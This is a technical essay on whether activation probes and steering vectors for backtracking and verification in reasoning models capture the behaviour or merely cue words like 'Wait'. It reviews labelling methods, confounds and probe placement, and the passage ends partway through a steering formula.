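# Testing whether activation probes for backtracking and verification detect more than cue words

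## What these probes measure and how a cue word can mislead them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, often thousands of words long, before it gives its final answer. This text is called the reasoning trace. Partway through a hard problem, the model may drop one approach and start another, which researchers call backtracking, or recheck a result, which they call verification. Both tend to come with the same few words, most often "Wait", but also "Hmm", "But" and "Actually". *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) lists about a dozen reversal phrases, and "Wait" makes up 87% of the matches.

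Since 2025, several research groups have looked for backtracking and verification in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. They report classifiers that detect backtracking and vectors that induce or suppress it. But if backtracking nearly always comes with the word "Wait", a classifier that detects only "Wait" will appear to detect backtracking. A cue word that accompanies the behaviour this closely is a lexical confound. The word and the behaviour can occur separately, though, and *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) defines backtracking without reference to words, as a lasting switch in the model's leading answer.

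### Activations, probes and directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Most work on backtracking takes activations from the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads and adds to. The sum starts as the embedding of the current token, a vector that identifies the word. After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum by an output matrix to get probabilities for the next token. The activation therefore carries information about both the current word and the upcoming one, whether or not it also represents a strategy such as backtracking.

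A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If a probe predicts the label well, information about the label is present in the activation, "independent of whether the model uses this information" (*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026).

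A contrastive direction needs no training. One takes the mean activation on examples with the behaviour and subtracts the mean on examples without it:

$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+}\mathbf{a}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{q \in D_-}\mathbf{a}(q)$$

Here $D_+$ is the set of examples with the behaviour, $D_-$ is the set without it, and $\mathbf{a}(p)$ is the activation for example $p$. We can use $\mathbf{u}$ as a probe by taking its dot product with a new activation, which gives a score. We can also use it to steer the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of $\mathbf{u}$ from the activations while the model generates text.

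Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels for the behaviour being studied. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active units, called features, in a very wide dictionary. Researchers then search the dictionary for features that are active during the behaviour they care about. The interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs on DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model R1, and Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* lists backtracking among the behaviours its features capture. The search itself can rely on cue words. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring method that ranks features by their activity at "reasoning moments", which the method finds by looking for tokens such as "Wait" and "Therefore".

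### The standard pipeline

The method for finding a backtracking direction comes from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. They then collected reasoning traces of up to 1,000 tokens from three small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 (Llama-8B, Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-14B). GPT-4o split the traces into spans and gave each span one of six labels. It was told only that backtracking is when the model "decides to change its approach".

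For every span with a given label, the researchers averaged the activations over the token just before the span and the span itself, up to ten tokens. They wanted to capture both the point of decision and the behaviour that follows. For $D_-$ they used the full dataset, including backtracking. If backtracking makes up a share $s$ of the data and every position counts equally, subtracting the overall mean gives $(1-s)$ times the vector from a comparison set without backtracking, so the vector is shorter but its direction is the same.

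To choose among the candidate vectors, one per layer, Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much adding each vector at the token before a labelled span would change the model's next-token prediction. They took the layer with the largest effect (layer 12 in Llama-8B, 17 in Qwen-1.5B, 29 in Qwen-14B) and then steered the models on 50 unseen tasks. Adding the backtracking vector raised the fraction of tokens that counted as backtracking, and subtracting it lowered that fraction.

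The average includes the cue word. In the annotated trace that Venhoff and colleagues publish, the model is working on a riddle about a thing with cities but no houses, and the backtracking span begins "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that *displays* cities". "Wait" is the first token of the span. A ten-token window contains one token before "Wait", "Wait" itself, and eight tokens after it, where the model can attend to it. The choice of layer also favors the cue word, because it depends on the next token after the decision point, which is "Wait" in this example.

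In the same example, just before "Wait", the model tries out a city without residential buildings and remarks that this "doesn't fit perfectly". That sounds like the point where it abandons the idea, but GPT-4o labelled it as example-testing and started the backtracking span at the cue word. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the labeller produced false positives and false negatives. This doesn't show that their vector represents only the word "Wait", but the way they constructed it doesn't rule that out. The steering result doesn't settle the question either, because a model that writes "Wait, perhaps" more often will probably get more backtracking labels whatever else it does.

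*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) later used the same difference of means and GPT-4o labels on the Llama-8B distillation, but took activations at a fixed offset before the ends of sentences. Even when this keeps the cue word itself out of the average, the average still reflects the model's tendency to write that word next.

### How far the word alone can go

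An invented example gives a feel for the size of the problem. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 sentence ends from a set of traces and labels each by whether backtracking follows. The counts come out like this:

| | "Wait" comes next | Another word comes next | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking follows | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No backtracking follows | 60 | 740 | 800 |

Now take a detector whose only input is whether "Wait" comes next. It is right on the 180 and on the 740, so its accuracy is 92%. (Answering "no backtracking" every time would already give 80%.)

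The other common measure is AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. This detector, which has no access to the reasoning, scores the positive higher when the positive has "Wait" and the negative doesn't, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.925 = 0.8325. The two tie with probability 0.16, which adds 0.08, so the AUC is about 0.91.

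Only 80 of the 1,000 cases could distinguish a backtracking probe from a "Wait" probe. In 20 of them the model backtracks without writing "Wait", and in the other 60 it writes "Wait" without backtracking. A perfect backtracking detector would therefore be only eight percentage points more accurate than one that detects the word.

Real data can be less extreme. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examined the sentences in which three 32-billion-parameter models propose an answer. One of seven cue words came next 52–62% of the time when the model later proposed an answer again, but under 2% of the time after the last proposal in the trace. Using the next word alone to tell a final proposal from an earlier one would therefore give an AUC of roughly 0.76 to 0.80.

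### Two things called verification

"Verification" is also ambiguous in the literature. It can mean the act of checking, as when the model substitutes the answer back into the equation or redoes the sum by another method. It can also mean an internal estimate that the answer is right, which can exist without any checking in the text.

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has "self-verification" in its subtitle and studies the model's estimate of whether its answer is correct. The researchers cut traces into chunks, each containing an intermediate answer, and trained a small classifier to predict from the activation at a chunk's last token whether that answer was correct. Its AUC was above 0.7 on every dataset and above 0.9 at best. Because the label is correctness, a cue word can't reveal it by itself. But cue words still affected which activations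 were used, because a new chunk began wherever a paragraph contained a keyword such as "wait" or "double-check".

The estimate seems to have a lot to do with whether the model turns back. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, built a direction in the model Qwen3-8B from dialogues that contain no mathematics. In these the model guesses a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs and a simulated user answers +1 or −1. The direction is the mean activation after the point where a paragraph satisfies the rule, minus the mean before it. On competition maths problems the projection onto this direction dropped sharply just before phrases like "Wait" and "Actually", and steering towards low value produced more backtracking. (The count of backtracking events was itself a count of phrases.)

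Still, a model's confidence in an answer is separable from whether it stops there. Cheng and colleagues asked their models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer. The rating had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with whether the model then stopped, where the imbalance of the data allowed at most 0.59. In some traces, the model seemed to settle for an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem. Models also often continued without changing their answer. In 84–89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it did so about five to nine times on average. Cheng and colleagues call what happens between these proposals backtracking, but if backtracking means abandoning a step, much of it looks more like checking.

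Anyone building a verification probe must first decide whether it should detect doubt or the act of checking. A probe that tracks doubt will fire before many checks but miss the routine ones.

### What a successful probe might be detecting

Suppose a probe scores well on held-out traces. There are at least five accounts of why.

A probe may detect the current word, which is a concern whenever activations are read at the cue word or after it. Venhoff and colleagues found that in the early layers of Llama-8B their vectors were close to the embeddings of particular tokens, so they avoided those layers. Skipping them removes the simplest form of the problem, but a later layer can still encode that "Wait" appeared three tokens earlier.

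A probe that reads activations before the cue word may detect the coming word. Cheng and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting activations at earlier answer proposals from those at final ones. They then applied the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the model's output matrix to show which tokens it directly promotes. The end of the direction associated with continuing promoted words like "However" and "But". In one of the three models, the end associated with stopping promoted the first token of the marker that closes the reasoning trace.

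The probe may instead detect a hesitant, talking-to-oneself style, of which "Wait" is only one example. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, point out that reasoning traces differ from direct answers in vocabulary and style throughout, so a contrast between the two picks up style as well as reasoning.

A less obvious confound is position in the trace. If backtracking clusters in some part of the trace, a probe can score better by detecting how far along the model is, and activations do carry some of this information. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to place a token in one of ten equal stretches of its trace. The probes were right 27–36% of the time, against 10% by chance, though they did worse on very long traces, and the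 researchers caution that the signal may partly reflect plain token position and expected length. The influence of position varies, and it explained little of one effect measured by Cheng and colleagues. In their data, high-confidence answers came later in the trace than low-confidence ones, but after they balanced the two groups for position, their confidence direction still shifted the probability of a cue word by 89% as much as before.

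Researchers hope that the probe detects the strategy itself. Ma and colleagues set three strict criteria for an SAE feature to do this. It must be much more active on text with the reasoning behaviour than on other text, stay inactive when typical phrases appear without the behaviour, and respond about the same to a paraphrase that keeps the logic. Of the candidate features they tested, 45–90% responded to a few injected words.

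If the wording changes, a probe that detects backtracking or verification should give different results from one that detects only cue words. Cue-free text keeps the behaviour but removes the cue words, while cue-only text has the cue words without the behaviour.

| What the probe detects | Score on cue-free text | Score on cue-only text |
|---|---|---|
| The current word | Low | High |
| The coming word | Low where the model gives cue words little probability | High where the model is likely to write a cue word |
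| A style of phrasing | High if only the cue goes, low if the whole passage becomes plain prose | High if the surrounding text is hesitant too |
| Position in the trace | Unchanged if the position is the same | Unchanged if the position is the same |
| The strategy | High | Low |

The position and strategy accounts make the same prediction for cue-free text, so if a probe still works after "Wait" is removed, that rules out little more than the current-word account. Deleting "Wait" from the next sentence doesn't test the coming-word account, because a language model reads from left to right and the deletion can't change an activation at the end of the current sentence. The probe's score will stay the same, which could be mistaken for robustness. The researcher has to change the text before the reading point, or find sentence ends where the model backtracks without "Wait" and others where it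 writes "Wait" and carries on. The invented data has 20 of the first kind and 60 of the second.

More than one account can be true at once, because a difference of means combines every average difference between the two sets, whether in word, register, position or strategy, into a single vector. *Reflection Steering* (2026) lists prompt and length signals and general reasoning activity among other things that its raw direction may contain. The method then takes out an estimate of the general-reasoning part, and the paper claims only that this removes one measured source of entanglement.

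There is also reason to expect these methods to overrepresent the cue word. Ma and colleagues stress that cue and reasoning are often coupled, but they use a simplified model that writes the activation as $\mathbf{h} = a\mathbf{v}_1 + b\mathbf{g}$. Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the cue, which is the same in every trace, and $\mathbf{g}$ is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread at random over many dimensions. They prove that the sparsity penalty in an SAE suppresses the $\mathbf{g}$ part, exponentially so as the number of dimensions grows, while the cue is comparatively easy to keep. Averaging also removes $\mathbf{g}$ in this model, because $\mathbf{g}$ has mean zero and the mean activation is therefore just $a\mathbf{v}_1$. A strategy that had its own consistent effect on the activations would survive the averaging, but whether real backtracking has such an effect is an empirical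 question.

A mixed probe would be hard to identify from its accuracy alone. On the invented data, one might rely on "Wait" in almost every case but also detect backtracking itself well enough to catch 10 of the 20 silent backtracks. Its accuracy would be 93%, one percentage point above the word-only detector's.

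## Labelling the behaviour without relying on cue words

A probe's score measures how well it matches the labels. If a researcher labels a sentence as backtracking whenever it opens with "Wait", a probe that detects only that opening word gets a perfect score. A probe that detects backtracking itself loses points whenever the model backtracks in a sentence that opens differently. Testing on held-out data doesn't solve this, because the same rule labelled that data too.

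### Keyword lists and LLM judges

Keyword lists are easy to run and reproduce. The phrase list in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* is a careful example. The researchers fixed it before running any interventions, and they use the count only to compare conditions, calling it a "surface measure". By this count, Qwen3-8B backtracked in every trace before it was trained on traces from a larger model, Kimi K3, and in 13% afterwards, close to the 11% for Kimi's own traces. We can't tell from the count whether the model had stopped reconsidering or had only stopped writing "wait". Asking the model to consider alternatives raised the count about 2.4-fold but didn't improve accuracy. The increase isn't very surprising, because the list also contains "alternatively".

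Researchers also disagree on which words to use. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, built a list from the most frequent words in 32 runs of the model QwQ-32B on competition maths. The list includes "wait" and "hmm", but also "now", "any" and "other", which are poor signs of reflection. They then extended it to every token containing one of the listed words, and had to remove "Ohio" by hand because it contains "oh".

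The choice of keyword list can change the conclusion. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) applied several measures to copies of OLMo-3 7B saved at successive points in its training. The frequency of ten reflective keywords used by DeepSeek nearly doubled, and a seven-keyword count from another project rose more than fivefold. But the number of revisions per 100 sentences, as labelled by a language model, fell by about a quarter.

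A language model used as a judge can label sentences by applying a definition of backtracking. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, split traces from 12 models into sentences and had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the sentences that backtrack. They wanted to capture strategy switches and reversals, whatever words the model used. But a judge that reads the trace as written still sees every "Wait", as GPT-4o did in the pipeline of Venhoff and colleagues. If the instructions also give "Wait" as an example of backtracking, the judge may do little more than match keywords.

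Roytburg and colleagues sensibly checked their backtracking measure by hand, but a hand check can miss a judge's reliance on cue words. In the invented data of 1,000 sentence ends, a judge that relied only on "Wait" would be right 92% of the time. A hand check of 50 random sentences would find about four mistakes, which would look like ordinary labelling noise.

### Where the word and the act come apart

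The accuracy of "Wait" as a label for backtracking depends on how often models write the word without backtracking and how often they backtrack without writing it.

Kou and colleagues approached this through the history of the word. A base model is a language model before anyone has trained it to follow instructions or solve problems. Reinforcement learning can turn it into a reasoning model by having it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that reach the right answer. The researchers examined 18 such runs, all from base models that almost never write "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed nearly absent, at under 0.06 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. (Its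 starting score is partly an artefact of the prompt format.)

The exception was General-Reasoner, which was trained from Qwen3-4B. After training, it wrote "wait" 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in what look like real self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that this behaviour was already latent in Qwen3-4B, whose later pretraining included more reasoning and synthetic data.

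Of 14 models that did not use "wait" before training on other models' reasoning traces, 13 picked it up. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opens sentences with "but" at a rate of 98.3 per 1,000 and with "perhaps" at 28.1, compared with 0.2 for "wait". A search for "Wait" would therefore find almost nothing to label in this model's traces.

The researchers also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences open with "Wait,", after which the model wrote "wait" 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Reinforcement learning seems to have suppressed sentence openers generally. When the researchers used "Next," instead, its frequency fell to 12% of its earlier level.

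I would not read too much into the accuracy gains, though.

These results show that a model can become good at maths without the word, but not that it backtracks without it. The model may instead solve more problems on the first attempt. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they counted words rather than the behaviour itself.

Studies that ban the cue words come closer to measuring the behaviour itself. Wang and colleagues set the scores of all their listed tokens so low that the model would almost never choose them. On the AIME 2025 competition, QwQ-32B's traces became 31% shorter, and its accuracy went from 66.7% to 68.0%. Some checking continued under the ban. In one published example, Qwen3-32B identifies and discards an extraneous root, then substitutes its solution back into both original equations, even though "check" and "verify" were banned. The unrestricted trace for the same problem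 derives essentially the same algebra five times, so some checking did disappear.

Smaller Qwen3 models, which were trained on a larger model's outputs, did worse under the ban, losing more than 12 percentage points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues think these models can no longer check their work properly without the banned words. That may be right, but the ban also covers "now", "any" and "other", and losing those could disrupt a small model's writing in ways unrelated to reflection.

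Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether models still reflect when the tokens that mark reflection are banned. They used two distilled models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-5.4-mini sort each response by whether the model reflected during the reasoning, after reaching an answer, both or neither. With the tokens banned, almost all of the 7B model's reflective responses to grade-school maths problems were still reflective. In one response the model writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding", rereads the problem and changes its answer.

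Asking the model in the prompt to avoid the words had different effects. On the same problems, it turned many reflective responses into unreflective ones, and on another benchmark it made "wait" more frequent. Such an instruction can therefore change the behaviour and leave the cue in place, when a researcher would want the opposite.

"Marker-free" here means free of the words on one list. Yu and colleagues ban "I", "Let" and "Using" but allow "But", which Wang and colleagues would have banned. The response just quoted later includes a self-correction in a sentence that starts with "But". The labels also apply to whole responses, so a probe builder can't use them to find which sentence contains the reflection.

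Models also write "wait" when they are not backtracking or verifying. During OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, the word's frequency rose from 4.9 to 12.4 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. On one problem that Kou and colleagues follow through training, the base model wrote it 10 times and the final model 36 times. Some of the later uses only restate a value that was already correct, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1." In a separate check, a panel of human annotators examined 27 occurrences from earlier in training, soon after the word had become common, and judged only 15 of them reflective.

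Even a reflective "wait" may introduce either backtracking or verification. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces short at successive points, prompted the model for an answer each time, and measured the probability it gave to the correct one. This probability often jumps suddenly, and they located the jump where the average over the next four steps most exceeds the average over the previous four. They call a "wait" before the jump "rethink" and one after it "recall". A typical "rethink" is "Wait, but actually", and a typical "recall" is "Wait, but let me double-check". The first sounds like backtracking and the second like verification, so a dataset labelled by "Wait" mixes the two.

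However, the split depends only on position. "Wait, that's interesting. So" counts as rethinking if it comes before the jump, even though it continues the current line of thought. Many rethinking uses are also not followed by progress toward the right answer. In s1.1-32B, a model trained on about 1,000 reasoning examples, only 1.6% of them preceded a rise of close to 100 percentage points in the probability of the right answer within the next 384 tokens. Large rises were about four times as likely after a rethinking "wait" in a model trained on about 800,000 examples. The study is correlational, and the researchers say an intervention would be needed to test what an individual "wait" does.

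However, Kou and colleagues cite *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that such turns in the text occur where probes detect a shift in the model's belief. If so, cue words are a reasonable place to start looking for changes of mind. But they aren't enough for labelling, because even if turns and shifts usually coincide, some shifts may occur without a turn in the text and some turns without a shift, and a keyword search would mislabel both.

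### Labelling by a change of answer

One alternative is to ignore the wording and label a reversal when the model's answer changes. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, the labels can't depend on wording because the model writes no reasoning. The model, HUGINN-0125, has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly before it answers. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can decode a proper answer after each one.

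The researchers gave the model 260 four-choice questions, each with the options in 25 different orders, and decoded 30 passes. They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three consecutive passes, a different option later led for at least three, and that second option was the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases. The model ended on the correct answer in 52% of them, so the label covers changes of answer whether or not they are improvements.

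In 72% of the reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which suggests that they aren't noise. The paper compares this with a chance level of 25%, but all the abandoned answers were among the three wrong options, so a third seems fairer. One weakness of the definition is that it sets no minimum probability. Early on, the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the four options, and an option that leads very slightly for three passes counts as a commitment.

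A probe builder can apply the idea to models that reason in text by combining it with Hwang and colleagues' truncation method. The builder cuts the trace at each paragraph break, prompts for a final answer, and records which answer leads. The builder then labels a reversal when one answer leads for several cuts in a row and another then leads for several more. Unlike Hwang and colleagues' jump, this label doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

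The label misses backtracking when a model abandons a method before it has any answer in mind, or switches methods and gets the same result. It locates a reversal only to within a paragraph or so, while a probe is applied at a single token. Prompting for an answer may also produce a guess that played no part in the reasoning. Positive examples will be scarce in models that keep proposing the same answer, as those studied by Cheng and colleagues usually did. The label is useless for verification because a successful check leaves the answer unchanged.

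Reading changed values directly from the text can be unreliable. Kou and colleagues wrote a rule to detect when a continuation restates the last quantity with a different value. Another language model confirmed a change in only 5 of the 50 passages that the rule flagged. The rule also missed all 19 of the judge-labelled revisions that this model considered value changes. Kou and colleagues had already excluded 172 of 300 starting passages because the rule could not extract an equation from the last step.

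### Injecting an error

A researcher can plant a mistake instead of waiting for the model to make one. Kou and colleagues took a run of correct steps and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether a cue word appeared within two sentences. The two texts are almost identical and neither needs a cue word, so cue words don't confound the label "contains an error".

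The results come as two rates. The hit rate $H$ is how often the cue word follows an error, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is how often it follows correct steps. A model that simply writes "wait" more often will raise both, so the researchers convert them into two measures from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and smaller proportions give negative numbers. A higher $d'$ means the word separates errors from correct steps better. A lower $c$ means the model writes the word more readily, whether or not a step is wrong.

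For the OLMo-3 base model, "wait" followed 47.1% of the passages with an error and 19.9% of those without. These rates give $z(0.471) = -0.07$ and $z(0.199) = -0.85$, so $d' = 0.77$ and $c = 0.46$ when calculated from the unrounded values. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%, which give $z(0.737) = 0.63$ and $z(0.254) = -0.66$, so $d'$ is about 1.3 and $c$ is about 0.01. The higher $d'$ means that "wait" had become a better signal of errors, and the lower $c$ means that the model also wrote it more readily.

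The word "wait" does carry information about errors, but it is a poor label for them. As a detector of the planted error, it has an AUC of about 0.64 in the base model and 0.74 in the trained one, whereas Kou and colleagues had predicted that the link would weaken with training. These figures come from a balanced set. If only one step in twenty contained an error, about seven in eight "wait"s would follow correct steps, even at the trained model's rates. A longer list of cue words performed worse, with a $d'$ of only 0.57 before training and 1.09 after.

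These numbers also don't transfer between models. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on reasoning traces, $d'$ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model but fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in a 32-billion-parameter one. Anyone who wants to treat "wait" as evidence of an error therefore needs to measure how well it indicates errors in the exact model they are studying.

The more serious problem for labelling is that the test records a word as its outcome, so it counts a miss if the model corrects the number without using that word. A probe trained to separate the two versions of the text would detect an error, whether or not the model acts on it. To label the correction itself, a researcher could check whether the continuation restores the correct number, which is known in advance here, and have people confirm a sample. Even then, the examples cover only arithmetic errors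 that the model didn't make itself. Backtracking from an unpromising but correct approach would need another source of labels.

### Hiding the cue from the judge

Another option is to hide the cue word from the judge. Kou and colleagues deleted the opening discourse word from each sentence before asking their main judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whether the sentence revised something. They then compared its labels with those of a panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training, who agreed on a label for each of 60 sentences from the base model and a late checkpoint.

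| Labeller | Revisions in the base model | Revisions late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Main judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second judge (gpt-oss-20b) | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Revisions became half as common according to the main judge's labels, but much more common according to the humans' labels. The main judge still did reasonably well on the usual measure, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It scored 0.64, compared with 0.71 for the second judge. But it labelled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions, and errors concentrated in one group can reverse a comparison between groups.

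Sixty sentences is a small sample, and the human figure of 15.9% has a 95% interval from 4.4% to 36.0%. Hiding the cue words clearly didn't make the judge reliable, but there is no matching result with the cue words left in, so masking may not be the cause. A 7-billion-parameter judge may not be good enough. Deleting one word also leaves the rest of the phrasing, and a phrase like "no, that can't be right" can still hint at the label.

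If a judge labels too many sentences with cue words as backtracking, and too few sentences without them, its labels will still be confounded with cue words, even if its overall agreement with humans is high. Probe builders should therefore measure agreement separately for sentences with and without cue words.

### The four cells and how to fill them

Whichever label one chooses, the result should be a table that crosses the behaviour with the cue. For backtracking it looks like this:

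| | Cue word present | No cue word |
|---|---|---|
| The model backtracks | Common in ordinary traces. Confirm that an answer or method really changes | Rare. Search for changed answers in sentences without cues, or ban the cue words during generation |
| The model does not backtrack | Less common. Look for "Wait" before a restatement, a routine check or a continuation of the same idea | Very common. Sample ordinary steps from similar positions in the trace |

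Verification needs a separate table from backtracking because the same sentence can belong in a different cell for each behaviour. For example, when "Wait, let me double-check" is followed by a check that succeeds, the cue appears without backtracking but with verification.

"Cue word" needs a definition too. Because the published lists differ so much, it seems safest to label a sentence "cue word present" only if it contains a word from a narrow list, and "no cue word" only if it contains none from a broad list. Sentences that open with "But" or "Perhaps" can then go in a separate group until the researcher decides how to treat them.

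Random sampling yields few examples for the rare cells. Only 20 of the 1,000 invented sentence ends are silent backtracks. If a probe catches 10 of those 20, its true detection rate could plausibly lie between 28% and 72%. If it caught half of 200 silent backtracks, the range would shrink to about 43–57%, but finding that many at random would require labelling about 10,000 sentence ends.

A text search can automatically set aside the cases with cue words, but only 20 of the remaining 760 are positives, or 2.6%. The changed-answer method can narrow the search further. If it flags half of the silent backtracks and 5% of everything else, it would flag 47 cases, 10 of them real, and a person would need to read about 940 flagged cases to collect 200 silent backtracks. All 200 would involve a changed answer, so it is worth labelling some unflagged cases too, to find out what the method misses.

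An automatic judge can't safely do that reading alone. On another set of passages, Kou and colleagues' main judge found 26.8% of the revisions that humans found and correctly marked 93.9% of the rest as not revisions. At those rates, it would find about 5 of the 20 silent backtracks and wrongly flag about 45 of the 740 other sentences. About nine in ten examples in the rarest cell would then be mislabelled. A probe could fail on that cell either because it relied on "Wait" or because the cell contained hardly any backtracking.

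Banning cue words during generation produces more examples of backtracking and verification without them, and these examples come from the same model that the probe will read. But a ban, like deleting the word afterwards, doesn't change the activations that led up to that point, so a probe that only detects an upcoming cue word would still fire wherever the model had been about to write "Wait". Researchers should therefore record the probability that the model gave to cue words before the ban took effect. Only examples where that probability was low can be evidence that the probe detects more than an upcoming cue word.

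To get passages with a cue word but no revision, one can insert "Wait," after a correct step and keep the continuations that carry on regardless. In the final OLMo-3 model, the judge labelled 20.8% of continuations after "Wait," as revisions, compared with 5.5% after an inserted "Next,". Most continuations after "Wait," therefore appear to contain no revision, but the judge missed most of the revisions that humans found in these passages. Natural examples are better where they exist, because the model generated the cue word itself.

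It also helps to record how many sentences each cell had before enrichment. A test set with 200 examples per cell is good for distinguishing between explanations of what a probe detects, but the probe's overall accuracy on it is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary traces, where the cells differ greatly in size. A researcher can estimate that accuracy by weighting the four results by the cells' original proportions.

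## Choosing the token at which activations are read

Suppose a trace contains "so the total is 14. Wait, that leaves out the last row." A backtracking probe could read the activation at "Wait", at the full stop before it or at "total", or it could read the average activation over the second sentence. The label is the same in each case, but the probe gets different information about it.

| Where the activation is read | What both classes share | What can still give the label away |
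|---|---|---|
| On the cue word, with other words as negatives | Nothing | The current word |
| On the cue word in both classes | The current word | The words that follow it |
| On the token just before the cue word | The current token, if the researcher matches it | The next word |
| Averaged over the sentence | Nothing | The current word, the next word and the rest of the wording |
| Several tokens earlier | Nothing, unless the researcher matches it | Doubt already in the text, and any later word the model can foresee |
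| Where the current and next tokens both match | Both tokens | The word after next |

Position in the trace can also give the label away in every row.

### On the cue word

The residual stream at the token "Wait" starts from that word's embedding. If the negative examples are sentences that open with other words, a linear probe can separate the classes by the word alone, so a high score is little evidence that the probe detects more than the cue word.

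Reading activations at the cue word makes more sense if every example in both classes is a "Wait", labelled by whether a revision follows. There should be enough examples of each kind, since models often write "wait" without reflecting. The probe then can't separate the classes by the current word, but it can still use information about the coming words. Hwang and colleagues describe two typical phrases, "Wait, but actually" and "Wait, but let me double-check", which differ only after "but". A probe at "Wait" might detect which of these the model is about to write. It also can't flag a backtrack before the cue word appears, and its training data contains no silent backtracks.

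### On the token just before it

The activation at the token before "Wait" can't reflect that word as an input, because the model hasn't written it yet. But at that position the model is already computing the probability that "Wait" comes next.

*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reads activations at this position in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model, and in the version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces. The positive examples are tokens immediately before "wait", often full stops or other closing punctuation. The negative examples are tokens of the same form with no reflection in the following 100 tokens. This is better than comparing a cue word with all other tokens, because both sets contain the same kinds of token.

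The pretrained model reflected in only about 0.6% of its own answers to MATH-500 problems. To get more examples, it was given the fine-tuned model's reasoning up to the point of reflection, and it reflected in 18.6% of its continuations.

Zhu and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. At layer 15 of 28, the reflective and non-reflective examples formed separate clusters in both models. They overlapped a lot in early layers and separated clearly by the last ones. Because the tokens matched, Zhu and colleagues concluded that any differences were "attributable to the model's decision to reflect".

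However, they identified reflection by matching a list of 17 keywords, and "wait" accounted for 97.2% of the matches. Nearly all the positives are therefore places where the model is about to write "wait", and the negatives are places where it isn't. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final-layer activation at that same token, so the two groups should differ there even if the model has no representation of reflection. Next-word prediction would also make the separation grow with depth. The same applies to the pretrained model, which also predicts the next word of the text it is given.

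The 100-token rule adds a smaller problem. In a stretch where "wait" appears every 60 tokens, no full stop can qualify as a negative, so the negatives come from parts of the text where "wait" is rarer. They may therefore differ from the positives in style and position as well as in the next word.

Zhu and colleagues then used the difference of means, $\mathbf{v}$, to steer the models. They replaced each activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the chosen layer with

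$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}\,\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}\rangle$$

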